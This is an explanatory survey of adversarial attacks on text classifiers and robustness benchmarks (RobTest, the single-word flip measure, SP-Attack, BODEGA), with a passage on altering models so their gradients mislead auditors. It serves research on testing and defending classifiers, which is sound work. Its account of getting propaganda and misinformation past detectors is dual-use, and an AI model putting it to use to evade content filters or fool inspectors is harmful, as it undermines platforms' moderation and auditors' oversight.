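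In *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration*, You and Lowd (2022) set out to compare several ways of dividing the work between humans and AI. They presented their system in May 2022 at NLP Power!, a workshop on efficient benchmarking. The system uses TextAttack's versions of BAE, PWWS and TextFooler, and offers four modes.

| Mode | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Auto | Rates a finished attack from the algorithm |
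| Manual | Rewrites the text alone, seeing only the classifier's prediction after each attempt |
| Select | Edits up to five key words that the algorithm has identified, using its lists of substitutes or typing in another word |
| Saliency | Edits any words, guided by a colouring of word importance that updates after each change |

A person can build on an algorithm's attack. For example, a positive review of a road-trip film mentioned "all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink". PWWS replaced "Blue" in the brand name with "disconsolate", a synonym for the mood, which changed the classifier's output from 62% positive to 84% negative. A person who saw which word PWWS had changed wrote "Pabst cheap beer" instead, and the classifier rated that version 83% negative.

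The new version reads far better, but it breaks the algorithm's rules. PWWS can only replace words, and the person also deleted one. "Cheap" is not a synonym of "Blue" either, though few readers would read it as a judgment of the film. You and Lowd acknowledge that their interactive modes loosen the constraints. If people do better than the algorithm, part of the gain may therefore come from the larger search space, the same problem that made GAversary hard to compare with BAE.

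The results so far come from a pilot in which You and Lowd used the system themselves and produced 532 examples. They fooled the classifier about as often with the algorithm's help as the algorithm did alone, but less often without help. They rated the texts from the three human modes as more grammatical and plausible than the automatic ones. These ratings are suggestive at best, because You and Lowd built the system and wrote many of the examples they rated. A study with about 54 outside participants and a separate group of online workers to rate the texts was still waiting for ethics approval.

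They also found that people needed fewer queries than the algorithm. Their plan counts each attempt by a participant as one query but leaves out the queries that prepare the display. Colouring the words of a 20-word sentence by importance takes about 20 queries before the person has tried anything. This omission matters for claims about what an attacker could do with few queries, though not for a developer.

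*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, the source of the 58% figure used earlier, describes a study in which 43 Mechanical Turk workers used an interface that coloured important words and showed the classifier's response to each swap. The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of IMDB reviews when they could change words freely, but on only 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse.

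TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% of the same reviews, and independent readers found that 93% of its successes kept the original sentiment. It therefore produced genuine adversarial examples for about 92% of the reviews (0.994 × 0.93), compared with about 28% for the workers (0.488 × 0.58). The workers used few queries but took an average of 111 minutes for four reviews.

The study shows that importance colouring and instant feedback aren't enough to make someone a good attacker. It had no comparison group without the colouring, so it can't show whether the colouring helped. The workers also had to find every swap themselves, so the result isn't evidence against tools that let people repair an algorithm's edits.

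### Google's Language Interpretability Tool

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presents LIT, a browser interface built at Google Research for examining how a language model behaves. Unlike the dashboards above, which start from an attack, LIT starts from a model and a dataset, and attacks are one of many things a user can try in it.

Its salience maps colour each word by its estimated importance, using either gradients or LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Its generators produce counterfactuals, which are edited inputs for testing how the prediction changes. They do this by translating a text into another language and back, substituting words or running HotFlip. A side-by-side view shows the results of two models on the same text, or of one model on two texts, so a user can compare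 an original with its altered version.

A counterfactual is not necessarily an adversarial example. One of LIT's word substitutions changes "great" to "terrible", and a good classifier should change its label in response. The user has to decide the correct label for each edited text. LIT is therefore well suited to finding possible weaknesses in a classifier, but the user still has to define a threat model and run an attack to measure how serious they are.

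Tenney and colleagues illustrate this with negation. They searched a set of film-review sentences for "not" and found 56, all of which their BERT model classified correctly. However, a model that fails on 5% of such sentences would still get all 56 right about one time in eighteen. These were also ordinary sentences, not chosen to cause errors. The researchers then edited individual examples by hand, which is a better test, though a very small one.

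The project is now called the *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, to reflect its support for images and tables as well as text, and is hosted on GitHub by PAIR, a Google research team. According to its GitHub page, LIT is a research project and not an official Google product. Version 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) dates to October 2024, let users inspect prompts for large language models such as Gemini and Llama on Google's cloud service. In 2020 the interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once, enough for most of the attack samples in earlier sections.

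PAIR intends LIT to help users determine, among other things, whether a prediction is due to "adversarial behavior" or to undesirable patterns in the training data, which they can't tell from a salience map alone.

### Two words that matter only together

The simplest importance score is the one that deletion-based attacks use to rank words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write it as

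g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where f(y | x) is the score for the predicted label y, and x₋ᵢ is the text without its i-th word. With access to the model, a tester can approximate the values for all words at once from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes in each word's vector.

Both methods examine words one at a time, which can hide the words that matter most. Suppose a classifier gives "The film was boring and the plot was terrible" a score of 0.95 for "negative", and the score stays at 0.95 if either "boring" or "terrible" is removed but falls to 0.30 if both are.

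| Words removed | Score for "negative" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | – |
| "boring" | 0.95 | 0 |
| "terrible" | 0.95 | 0 |
| Both | 0.30 | −0.65 |

The two words each have an importance of zero, but together they account for the whole prediction. A salience map would leave both uncoloured. An attack that edits words in order of importance would edit these last, and a user who followed the map would look for weaknesses elsewhere.

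A map can also mark words as important without showing how they interact. For the sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", LIT's maps mark "not" and "ultimate" as important to the negative prediction. When Tenney and colleagues deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made the prediction mildly positive, even though "worst" is a much more negative word, because "not the worst" is faint praise.

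### Evidence that attributions mislead

Feng and colleagues tested importance scores with input reduction, a method that repeatedly removes a low-scoring word for as long as the prediction stays the same. If the scores reflected what a person would consider important, the last remaining words would be the key ones.

When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still picked the right answer from the accompanying paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the reduced texts averaged about two words. People who saw the reduced texts scored 31.7 on reading comprehension, compared with 80.6 for people who saw the originals. On questions about images, the scores were 40.6 and 76.1. When people were asked to choose between a reduced text and one with words removed at random, they split almost evenly.

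Most of these tests used questions or pairs of sentences, but Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification. They also found that importance scores are unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed a single word that had seemed not to matter.

An importance score can look wrong to a human reader and still describe the model accurately. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" received the lowest importance score, although readers need it to know which team the question is about. The score was accurate because the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 when the word was removed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence on fragments that have no sensible answer. When they trained models to be less certain about reduced texts, the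 reduced reading comprehension questions averaged about five words instead of two, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

A one-word question is also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's behaviour on it is weak evidence about how it handles the full sentence. The same objection applies, less strongly, to every importance score computed by deleting words.

A developer who wants to mislead inspectors can alter a model so that its gradients point to irrelevant words while its predictions barely change, as Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. In their sentiment test, the share of sentences in which a stopword ranked as most important rose from 13.9% to 97.2%, although the altered model agreed with the original on 99% of predictions. With integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from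 a blank input to the real one, the share stayed at 10.0%, but a stronger version of the manipulation raised it to 46.7%.

Misleading gradients are mainly a problem for auditors, who inspect models that other people have built. A developer debugging their own classifier has no reason to sabotage the display. Misleading gradients also matter for robustness tests, because HotFlip uses gradients to choose its edits. It needed more changes to succeed against the altered models, so a classifier could appear more robust without making better predictions. Wang and colleagues recommend using several different kinds of analysis. Methods that only query the model are unaffected by misleading gradients, though they have other vulnerabilities.

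### Finding a bad edit and explaining a failure

The same screen may serve people repairing adversarial examples, who need to know which edits are bad, and people fixing the classifier, who need to know why it failed. If it helps people repair examples, that is not evidence that it helps them fix the classifier.

People find bad edits mostly by comparing the original and edited texts. Highlighting the changed words helps a lot and requires no claim about the classifier. The dashboard's colouring of words by how well they fit the context can also help, although it comes from a separate language model and so doesn't show why the classifier made its mistake. A fair test would give people texts with known bad edits, with and without the display, and measure how many edits they find and how long they take. None of the tools described here has results from such a test.

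To explain a failure, a tester has to change the input and see what happens. Adversarial examples are convenient for this because they contain few edits. With six swaps, as in the film review, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of original and substituted words. The classifier has already labelled the original and the final text, so 62 more queries would show which combinations change the label. If every successful version replaced "disappointment" with "surprise", the attack would depend on the one swap that misstates the reviewer's opinion. If some versions worked without that swap, the tester could restore "disappointment" and still have an adversarial example. Testing combinations also reveals the joint effect of pairs like "boring" and "terrible", which single-word scores do not measure.

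Testing every combination of swaps takes many more queries as the number of swaps grows. Twenty swaps have over a million combinations, but undoing each swap and each pair of swaps takes only 20 + 190 = 210 queries, which is enough to find most simple interactions.

A complete set of combinations shows only which edits the error depends on. To find out why the classifier learned to respond to them, the tester has to look at the training data. In an example from Tenney and colleagues, a model that summarises news incorrectly wrote that a cricketer had lost the captaincy to a "former captain". They used LIT to retrieve the 25 most similar training texts and found "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times, which suggests that the model had picked up a habitual phrase. To confirm this, they would have had to retrain the model without those texts and check whether the error disappeared.

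## Scoring the classifier instead of the attack: RobTest and the single-word measure

A developer choosing between two classifiers needs to know more than an attack's success rate. If TextFooler succeeds on 40% of texts, the developer still doesn't know how well the classifier handles typos, or whether the attack could have succeeded by changing just one word. Two frameworks try to describe the classifier itself. RobTest scores it on eight kinds of edit at several strengths, while a measure from MIT counts how often replacing a single word changes its prediction.

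### Three complaints about earlier tests

Chen, Gao and colleagues introduced RobTest in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023). They argue that researchers test classifiers in ways that suit a contest between attacks and defences, not the needs of people who deploy classifiers. Chen and Gao had previously worked on ROCKET, the attack on abuse filters described earlier.

Their first complaint is that many studies use only one attack or one fixed set of difficult texts, even though a classifier that handles changed verb endings may still fail on typos.

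They also object that most attacks use only the classifier's scores, although developers testing their own model have full access to it. They add that most studies test only whether some altered version of a text fools the classifier, not how many versions do.

The third complaint is that many adversarial examples are invalid. When Chen and colleagues had people check examples from three attacks, only 25.5% from a BERT-based word attack, 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typo attack were valid. One attack had changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way" in a positive review. Researchers often filter out invalid examples with one similarity threshold for every attack, but this filter can also reject a review with a few harmless typos.

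### Eight kinds of edit

RobTest's edits range from single characters to whole sentences. The examples in the table all start from the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy."

| Kind of edit | Example | Who might write it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "swet adn playful" | Ordinary users and attackers |
| Look-alike characters | "ŝmârt" | Ordinary users and attackers |
| Similar-sounding spelling | "romentic" | Ordinary users and attackers |
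| Synonym | "naughty" for "playful" | Ordinary users |
| Word that fits the context | "teleplay" for "comedy" | Ordinary users |
| Inflection | "watched" for "watch" | Ordinary users |
| Syntax | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy" | Ordinary users |
| Distraction | "True is not False" at the end | Attackers |

RobTest has eleven tests in total. It runs each kind of character edit in two versions. One simulates ordinary users and changes at most one character per word, while the other simulates attackers and can garble a word completely.

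Each test can use different amounts of information about the classifier. A rule-based test makes its edits without using the classifier's output. A score-based test masks words to rank their importance, then edits the most important ones. RobTest also has a gradient-based mode, but Chen and colleagues found no advantage in it during pilot runs and left it out of their main experiments.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

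RobTest creates many altered versions of each text and calculates two scores from them. Average-case robustness is the fraction of a text's versions that the classifier gets right, averaged over all texts. Worst-case robustness is the share of texts for which the classifier gets every version right.

For example, if two texts have 100 versions each, and the classifier gets all versions of one text right and 98 of the other, its average-case robustness is 99% and its worst-case robustness is 50%.

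The average case is the right measure when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. For example, a company that sorts customer reviews wants to know how many it will mislabel because of accidental typos. The worst case matters when an attacker can keep trying. A spammer who can test 100 versions of a message needs only one that gets through. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a test's purpose should determine its design, so a test of a spam filter whose attackers have no access to the model should differ from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system.

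The average score depends on how the test generates its edits, and random typos may differ from the ones people make on a phone. The worst-case score depends on the number of versions tested, because each extra version is another chance to find an error.

### What RobTest found in RoBERTa

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, on classifying sentiment, news topics and toxic comments. They used 1,000 texts per dataset and at least 100 altered versions of each text at each strength. The table shows results for the smaller model on SST-2 film-review sentences, with typos an attacker might make. The columns give the share of characters changed.

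| Test | 0% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, average | 95.3 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 65.5 | 54.4 | 82.7 |
| Rule-based, worst | 95.3 | 35.5 | 13.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 21.4 |
| Score-based, average | 95.3 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 48.0 | 63.8 |
| Score-based, worst | 95.3 | 66.3 | 45.0 | 18.8 | 5.8 | 49.8 |

With 5% of characters changed at random, RoBERTa labels 90.1% of the altered texts correctly, but it labels every altered version correctly for only 35.5% of the original texts. A company worried about careless typing might accept this, but one worried about abuse would not.

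The gap also shows that RoBERTa's errors cluster in some of the texts. It labelled all 100 altered versions correctly for more than a third of the texts. If every version had the same independent 90.1% chance of a correct label, the chance of this for any one text would be 0.901¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. For the other texts, RoBERTa got about 85% of versions right on average.

The score-based test has more information than the rule-based one, yet it gives a higher worst-case score. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because it edits only the important words and so searches a smaller space. Its versions of a text probably resemble each other and tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who could run both tests would leave RoBERTa with a worst-case score of at most 35.5% at this strength.

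The larger RoBERTa did better on SST-2 under every kind of edit. This may partly reflect better performance on ordinary text, which Chen and colleagues did not separate from robustness.

### How the final score weights strength

RobTest controls validity by giving more weight to weaker edits, on the assumption that smaller changes are more likely to preserve the meaning. It measures strength, or degree, differently for each level of edit:

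- For character edits by attackers, it is the edit distance divided by the number of characters.
- For word edits and ordinary users' character edits, it is the share of words changed.
- For sentence edits, it is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two texts.

A degree of 0.1 can mean one character in ten or one word in ten, so the edits in two tests with the same degree may not be equally strong.

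To calculate the final score, RobTest starts with the result at the highest degree, θ₁, and works down to the lowest, θₙ. It sets R₁ = θ₁ and then calculates

Rₜ = βRₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ, for t = 2, …, n.

With β = 0.5, the lowest degree of perturbation gets half the weight in the final score and the next lowest gets a quarter. The formula gives the published score of 21.4 when applied to the worst-case results of the rule-based typo test, from 60% of characters altered down to 5%.

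In Chen and colleagues' formula, a smaller β puts less emphasis on heavily edited texts, although they say it puts more. The same worst-case results would give a score of about 33 with β = 0.1 and about 5 with β = 0.9. A tester who followed their written advice for a high-stakes use would make the classifier look more robust.

The range of degrees affects the score just as much. The toolkit's GitHub page, THUNLP's *RobTest*, gives a default range of 0.1 to 0.6, which excludes the 0.05 used in the paper. Leaving out that degree would lower the score from 21.4 to about 7.3 for the same classifier.

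### Whether weaker edits are valid

Chen and colleagues checked their assumption by showing three people 50 successful adversarial examples for each kind and degree of edit. An example counted as valid if the original label still applied and the parts of the text that determine the label kept their meaning. The table gives the percentage of valid examples for some of the tests.

| Edit | Degree 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
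|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos by attackers | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 |
| Similar-sounding spellings by attackers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inflection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Distraction | 98 | 94 | 94 | 82 |
| Context words | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 |
| Synonyms | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
| Syntax | – | 28 | 6 | 2 |

Examples are less likely to be valid as edits get stronger. Chen and colleagues found that the degree of editing tracked human judgements of validity better than grammar checks, sentence similarity or a language model's estimate of fluency did. The weighting works well for typos because most of the score comes from degrees at which nearly all examples are valid.

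Giving most of the weight to weak edits works poorly for synonyms, because even at the lowest degree more than half of the successful examples are invalid, and a single invalid one can make a text fail the worst-case test. For similar-sounding spellings, this weighting gives too little weight to strong edits that are valid. Chen and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the human ratings as weights, which would address both problems.

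### Counting single-word changes

Synonym attacks often need few edits. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, attacked BERT on the MR film reviews and found that 49.2% of TextFooler's successes changed only one word. For BAE and CLARE, the figure was about 66%. The same words also recurred in successful attacks. For example, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made the classifier label it technology news.

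An advantage of single-word changes is that a program can test all of them. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, a 20-word text has 20 × 9,999 = 199,980 possible single-word replacements, not counting those that replace a word with itself. The table shows how long it would take to test every possible change at 1,000 queries per second.

| Words replaced | Possible texts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 200,000 | 200 seconds |
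| 2 | About 19 billion | 220 days |
| 3 | About 1.1 quadrillion | 36,000 years |

Xu and colleagues define two measures based on these replacements. Let D⁺ be the training texts that the classifier f labels correctly, and V its vocabulary. For a text x and a word w, S(x, w) is the set of texts made by replacing one word of x with w. The word w flips x if f mislabels at least one text in S(x, w).

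The single-word flip capability of w is the share of texts it flips:

κ(w) = (number of texts in D⁺ that w flips) / |D⁺|.

The classifier's robustness against single-word changes is the share of text-word pairs without a flip:

ρ(f) = (number of pairs (x, w) in D⁺ × V where w does not flip x) / (|D⁺| × |V|).

ρ therefore equals 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary. The 20-word text contributes 10,000 pairs, one per word in the vocabulary. If 1,500 of those words flip its classification in at least one position, that leaves 8,500 pairs without a flip, and ρ for that text alone is 85%.

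The measure combines RobTest's two ways of scoring. It takes the worst case over positions, since one vulnerable position is enough to flip the classifier's prediction, but averages over words and texts.

### Estimating the measure

Xu and colleagues needed 197 hours on one graphics processor to test every replacement in 1,000 texts for AG News, and 115 hours for MR. BERT's exact ρ was 90.9% on the news articles and 83.8% on the reviews. For the average news article, 9.1% of the vocabulary, or about 1,800 of the 20,000 words tested, can therefore change BERT's label.

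To avoid the full search, they developed an algorithm called EUBA, short for "efficient upper bound algorithm". It works on one text at a time:

1. It masks one word and calculates the classifier's log score for the correct label, along with the gradient of that score with respect to the mask's vector.
2. It uses the gradient to estimate the score for every word in the vocabulary at that position. If g is the gradient, the estimate for a word w is log f(y | masked text) + g · (e_w − e_mask), where e_w and e_mask are the vectors of the word and the mask.
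3. After repeating this for every position, it tests the most promising replacements on the classifier, and stops after m failures in a row.
4. It then tries words that have already flipped many texts with the same label, each in its most promising position, until it again reaches m failures in a row.

For a 20-word text, 20 gradient calculations are enough to rank about 200,000 replacements. EUBA counts only flips it has confirmed with a query, so any flips it misses make its estimate of ρ too high. With the default m = 512, it estimated ρ at 91.5% for the news articles and 86.4% for the reviews, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%.

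### SP-Attack

To attack a classifier, SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them in every position of the target text, in random order, until it has found 50 flips or run out of candidates. It then outputs the flip with the highest combined score for similarity and fluency. Xu and colleagues count the result as a success only if its cosine similarity to the original exceeds 0.8.

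The attack succeeded on at least 73% of texts in each of the eight combinations of dataset and classifier tested. Against BERT, its success rate was 93.5% on MR and 82.7% on AG News. CLARE, which can change several words, reached 90.0% and 84.4%, respectively.

SP-Attack needs an average of 470 queries per MR review, while CLARE needs 1,460. But estimating κ beforehand takes another 12,242 queries per text. If the attacker estimates κ on 1,000 texts, SP-Attack uses fewer queries overall than CLARE only after about 12,400 attacks. Estimating κ also requires white-box access. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who calculates κ and leaks the most effective words to others, who would then need very little access to the classifier.

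### Whether the correct label survives

The definitions of κ and ρ ignore meaning and fluency. A replacement counts as a flip whenever the classifier's prediction differs from the original label, even if the replacement changes the correct label. This may not matter much on AG News. "Linux" flips 49% of the articles, but replacing one word of a sports report with "Linux" doesn't make it technology news.

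On MR, most of the ten words with the highest κ are negative, such as "never". Replacing a word with "never" can reverse a reviewer's opinion, and the classifier should then change its label. A better sentiment classifier could have a lower ρ because it would correctly change its label in more of these cases. Xu and colleagues removed each of the ten words from reviews that contained it, and for eight of them the classifier still labelled over 70% of the reviews correctly. This suggests that the rest of the review often carries the sentiment, but not that inserting "never" leaves the sentiment unchanged.

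In a human check of SP-Attack's output, two Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the original label still fitted each altered version of 100 texts per dataset. TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all succeeded on these texts.

| | Original label kept, AG News | Success rate × label kept | Original label kept, MR | Success rate × label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 52% | 69% | 50% |
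| CLARE | 82% | 69% | 83% | 75% |
| SP-Attack | 87% | 72% | 93% | 87% |

The products estimate the share of texts with a genuine adversarial example, assuming the checked texts are typical. SP-Attack's product is higher than CLARE's on both datasets, although CLARE had the higher raw success rate on AG News. The ratings support the claim that changing one word does less damage than changing several. They don't validate ρ, because SP-Attack filters its output for similarity and fluency, whereas ρ counts every flip.

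Chandler's (2025) MIT News article, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, describes a different check, in which a large language model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The paper instead describes a sentence encoder, a BERT-based fluency score and the human ratings. Chandler also writes that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications, but the paper's 49.4% is the share of reviews that such a word can flip. The average word flips 16.2% of reviews, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of all flips.

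### SP-Defense

SP-Defense trains the classifier on texts with one replaced word. In each batch of training texts, half get the replacement predicted to do the most damage, based on the gradient. Each of the others either stays as it is or has a word replaced with a random one or with one that is much more common in another category. The table shows the effect on BERT, with figures in percent.

| | ρ on training texts | ρ on test texts | SP-Attack success | TextFooler success |
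|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.5 → 97.4 | 90.1 → 94.1 | 82.7 → 33.7 | 65.2 → 60.9 |
| MR | 86.4 → 99.8 | 77.2 → 83.1 | 93.5 → 61.8 | 72.4 → 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 74.7 → 90.0 | 76.6 → 80.5 | 82.1 → 68.8 | 63.6 → 62.8 |
| Hate speech | 72.6 → 96.6 | 71.4 → 92.5 | 92.1 → 64.4 | 57.2 → 55.8 |

Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by at most 1.3 points. The defence helps against the attack it resembles, but it reduces TextFooler's success rate much less on most datasets. On AG News, training with SP-Defense took 1.4 hours, compared with 15 hours for adversarial training with A2T.

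The original definition of ρ uses training texts, which is a problem for a defence that trains on altered versions of the same texts. On MR, ρ reached 99.8% for the training texts but only 83.1% for the test texts. The paper's headline gain of 14.6 points for BERT comes from training texts, and the average gain on test texts is 8.7 points. The test figure is the better one for comparing defences.

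Extra training with random word replacements is a useful control. On AG News, this training alone reduced SP-Attack's success rate from 82.7% to 66.2%. The 66% that Chandler compares with SP-Defense's 33.7% seems to come from this result.

A higher ρ doesn't guarantee a lower attack success rate. For distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, training with random replacements raised ρ on MR test texts from 72.7% to 78.1%, but SP-Attack's success rate also rose, from 73.2% to 92.2%. After this training, fewer words could flip the average review, but the strongest 50 words flipped more reviews.

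### The Fibber library

Xu's 2023 MIT thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, introduced the single-word attack and Fibber, a Python library for comparing ways to rewrite text. According to its GitHub page, Data to AI Lab's *Fibber*, the library includes datasets, attacks, a defence and a benchmark. Fibber scores fluency with the language model GPT-2 and similarity with a sentence encoder, and tests the rewritten texts on a BERT classifier.

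Fibber can also run TextAttack's attacks. When one of them fails, Fibber returns the original text, which gets a perfect similarity score. Averaging similarity over all outputs would therefore favour attacks that fail often, so testers should average over successes only. Fibber's benchmark ranks attacks by their number of wins, so it scores attacks, whereas ρ scores the classifier.

### Failures by kind, strength and text

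RobTest gives separate scores for its eleven tests, so a developer can see that a classifier handles inflections but fails on typos. The single-word measure covers only one kind of edit, so a classifier with a ρ of 99% could still fail on every misspelled text. But κ, unlike RobTest's scores, identifies the words that cause the failures.

Neither summary number reflects the strength of the edits. Replacing one word changes about 2% of a typical AG News article but 5% of an SST-2 sentence, so ρ isn't comparable between datasets. In RobTest, a classifier that scores 80% at the lowest degree and zero at all others gets a final score of 40%, the same as one that scores 40% at every degree. Work on image classifiers, such as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), has avoided this problem by plotting robustness against attack strength. RobTest's full reports contain similar curves, which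 are more useful than the final score. Composite scores for attacks, such as the one in the misinformation benchmark BODEGA, lose detail in the same way.

Neither κ nor ρ shows which texts fail. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 words flip one text and none flip another. Then ρ is 85%, the same as if 1,500 words flipped each text, even though one text is safe from single-word changes in the first case and neither is in the second. Xu and colleagues calculate κ and ρ from a full table of flips, which a tester could also use to report how much of the vocabulary flips each text.

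Trying every word in every position without changing the classifier's label proves that no single-word replacement from that vocabulary can fool the classifier on that text, which is a small case of certified robustness. EUBA can't prove this because it stops early. A full search can, and it takes about seven minutes per MR review, or 12 hours for 100 reviews. Restricting the replacements to close synonyms would make the search much faster and exclude words like "never". Under Morris and colleagues' strict word threshold, the average word has only 0.72 substitutes, so a 20-word text would need about 14 queries.

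## BODEGA: testing classifiers that flag misinformation

Social media platforms use text classifiers to flag misinformation, and people whose posts are rejected have a reason to reword them and try again. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) built the BODEGA benchmark for this situation in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. It supplies datasets, trained classifiers and a scoring rule, and takes its attacks from OpenAttack. BODEGA scores an attack partly by how similar each successful edit is to the original text, rather than setting a minimum similarity and counting successes as most tests do.

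### Four kinds of misinformation

| Task | Text | What counts as non-credible | Average length | Share non-credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | News article | The outlet is strongly biased to the left or right | 709 words | 50% |
| Propaganda | Sentence from a news article | It uses one of 14 propaganda techniques | 24 words | 29% |
| Fact checking | Claim with evidence from Wikipedia | The evidence refutes the claim | 41 words | 51% |
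| Rumours | Twitter thread about a news event | The first post has no reliable source | 320 words | 33% |

The average lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), a later study on the same data. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which uses the same datasets, also notes how much the lengths vary. BODEGA sets aside about 400 texts per task for the attacks.

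The four tasks differ in how easily an edit can change the correct label. In fact checking, changing one digit can make a true claim false. In news bias detection, an article's label depends only on its publisher, so formally no edit can change it, even one that removes all the bias.

### What the attacker knows and wants

BODEGA's attacker sees the classifier's label and score, knows its general design and has its training data, but not its parameters. Przybyła and colleagues call this grey-box access. They consider white-box access unrealistic because platforms keep their models private and update them often. They also think the black-box setting assumes the attacker knows too little, since developers tend to build on the same few language models. The attacker can make unlimited queries, but BODEGA records how many.

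In the untargeted setting, any change in the classifier's prediction counts as a success, even from a wrong label to the right one. This is looser than the attack success rate used so far. The targeted setting is the better test of a content filter. It uses only non-credible texts that the classifier correctly flagged, and an attack succeeds only if it gets them labelled as credible.

The attacker may edit any part of the input, including the replies in a Twitter thread and the Wikipedia evidence in a fact check. Przybyła and colleagues argue that this is possible in practice, because anonymous accounts can post replies and anyone can vandalise Wikipedia. However, an attacker who can reword a post may not be able to change the evidence against it. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) treats attacks on content, social context and evidence as separate threats.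 A developer whose fact checker uses a protected database should let the attack edit only the claim.

### The score

For an original text x and its altered version x′, the score is

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and lies between 0 and 1. For longer texts, BODEGA matches up the sentences and averages their ratings. Character similarity is

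1 − (edit distance between x and x′) / (length of the longer text).

A successful edit with a semantic similarity of 0.7 and a character similarity of 0.9 therefore scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and a failed one scores zero. The attack's overall score is the average over all attacked texts, so an attack that succeeds on 60 of 100 texts, scoring 0.63 on each, gets 0.6 × 0.63 ≈ 0.38.

Very different attacks can get the same score. The table shows two results against BERT in the targeted propaganda test. BERT-ATTACK replaces words with ones that BERT suggests, and DeepWordBug introduces typos.

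| | BERT-ATTACK | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences that got through | 79% | 64% |
| Semantic similarity | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Character similarity | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Queries per sentence | 100 | 36 |
| BODEGA score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug both score 0.50, but they differ in ways the score doesn't show. BERT-ATTACK gets more propaganda past the classifier, while DeepWordBug stays closer to the original text and needs about a third as many queries, which the formula leaves out. A spell-checker might stop many of DeepWordBug's edits but few of BERT-ATTACK's.

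The character term also penalises legitimate paraphrases. Turning "The cat sat on the mat" into "The mat was where the cat sat" takes 13 single-character edits, and the longer sentence has 29 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 13/29 ≈ 0.55. Even with a semantic similarity of 1, this paraphrase can't score above 0.55. "The bat sat on the mat" has a character similarity of 0.95, so it would outscore the paraphrase with a BLEURT semantic similarity of only 0.58.

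The character term can decide which attack scores higher. A 2024 study by Przybyła and colleagues compared two versions of an attack that rewords text with a language model, one using whole rewordings and the other only some of the changes. Against BERT on propaganda, whole rewordings changed the prediction for 56% of sentences and scored 0.16, with a semantic similarity of 0.54 and a character similarity of 0.46. The partial version changed it for 39% but scored 0.23, with similarities of 0.71 and 0.82. Without the character term, whole rewordings would lead by 0.30 to 0.28, although their low semantic similarity suggests that many had lost some meaning.

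Przybyła and colleagues included the character term to give credit for edits that look almost the same to a reader, such as "ca||" for "call". But because the formula multiplies numbers no greater than 1, high character similarity can't make up for a low BLEURT score. They suggest weighting the terms differently for each kind of text, which would require a study of which changes readers accept.

### Which texts were easiest to attack

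Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers: an LSTM trained from scratch, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma. The table shows the attack with the highest average score across the four classifiers for each task in the untargeted setting.

| Task | Best attack | Score | Predictions changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
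| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 | 90% | 910 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 0.49 | 84% | 887 |
| Fact checking | BERT-ATTACK | 0.57 | 83% | 153 |
| Rumours | BERT-ATTACK | 0.25 | 62% | 860 |

These query counts include failed attacks, unlike those of Yoo and colleagues. On propaganda, the genetic attack scored slightly higher than BERT-ATTACK but needed many more queries. BERT-ATTACK scored 0.46 with 76 queries per sentence.

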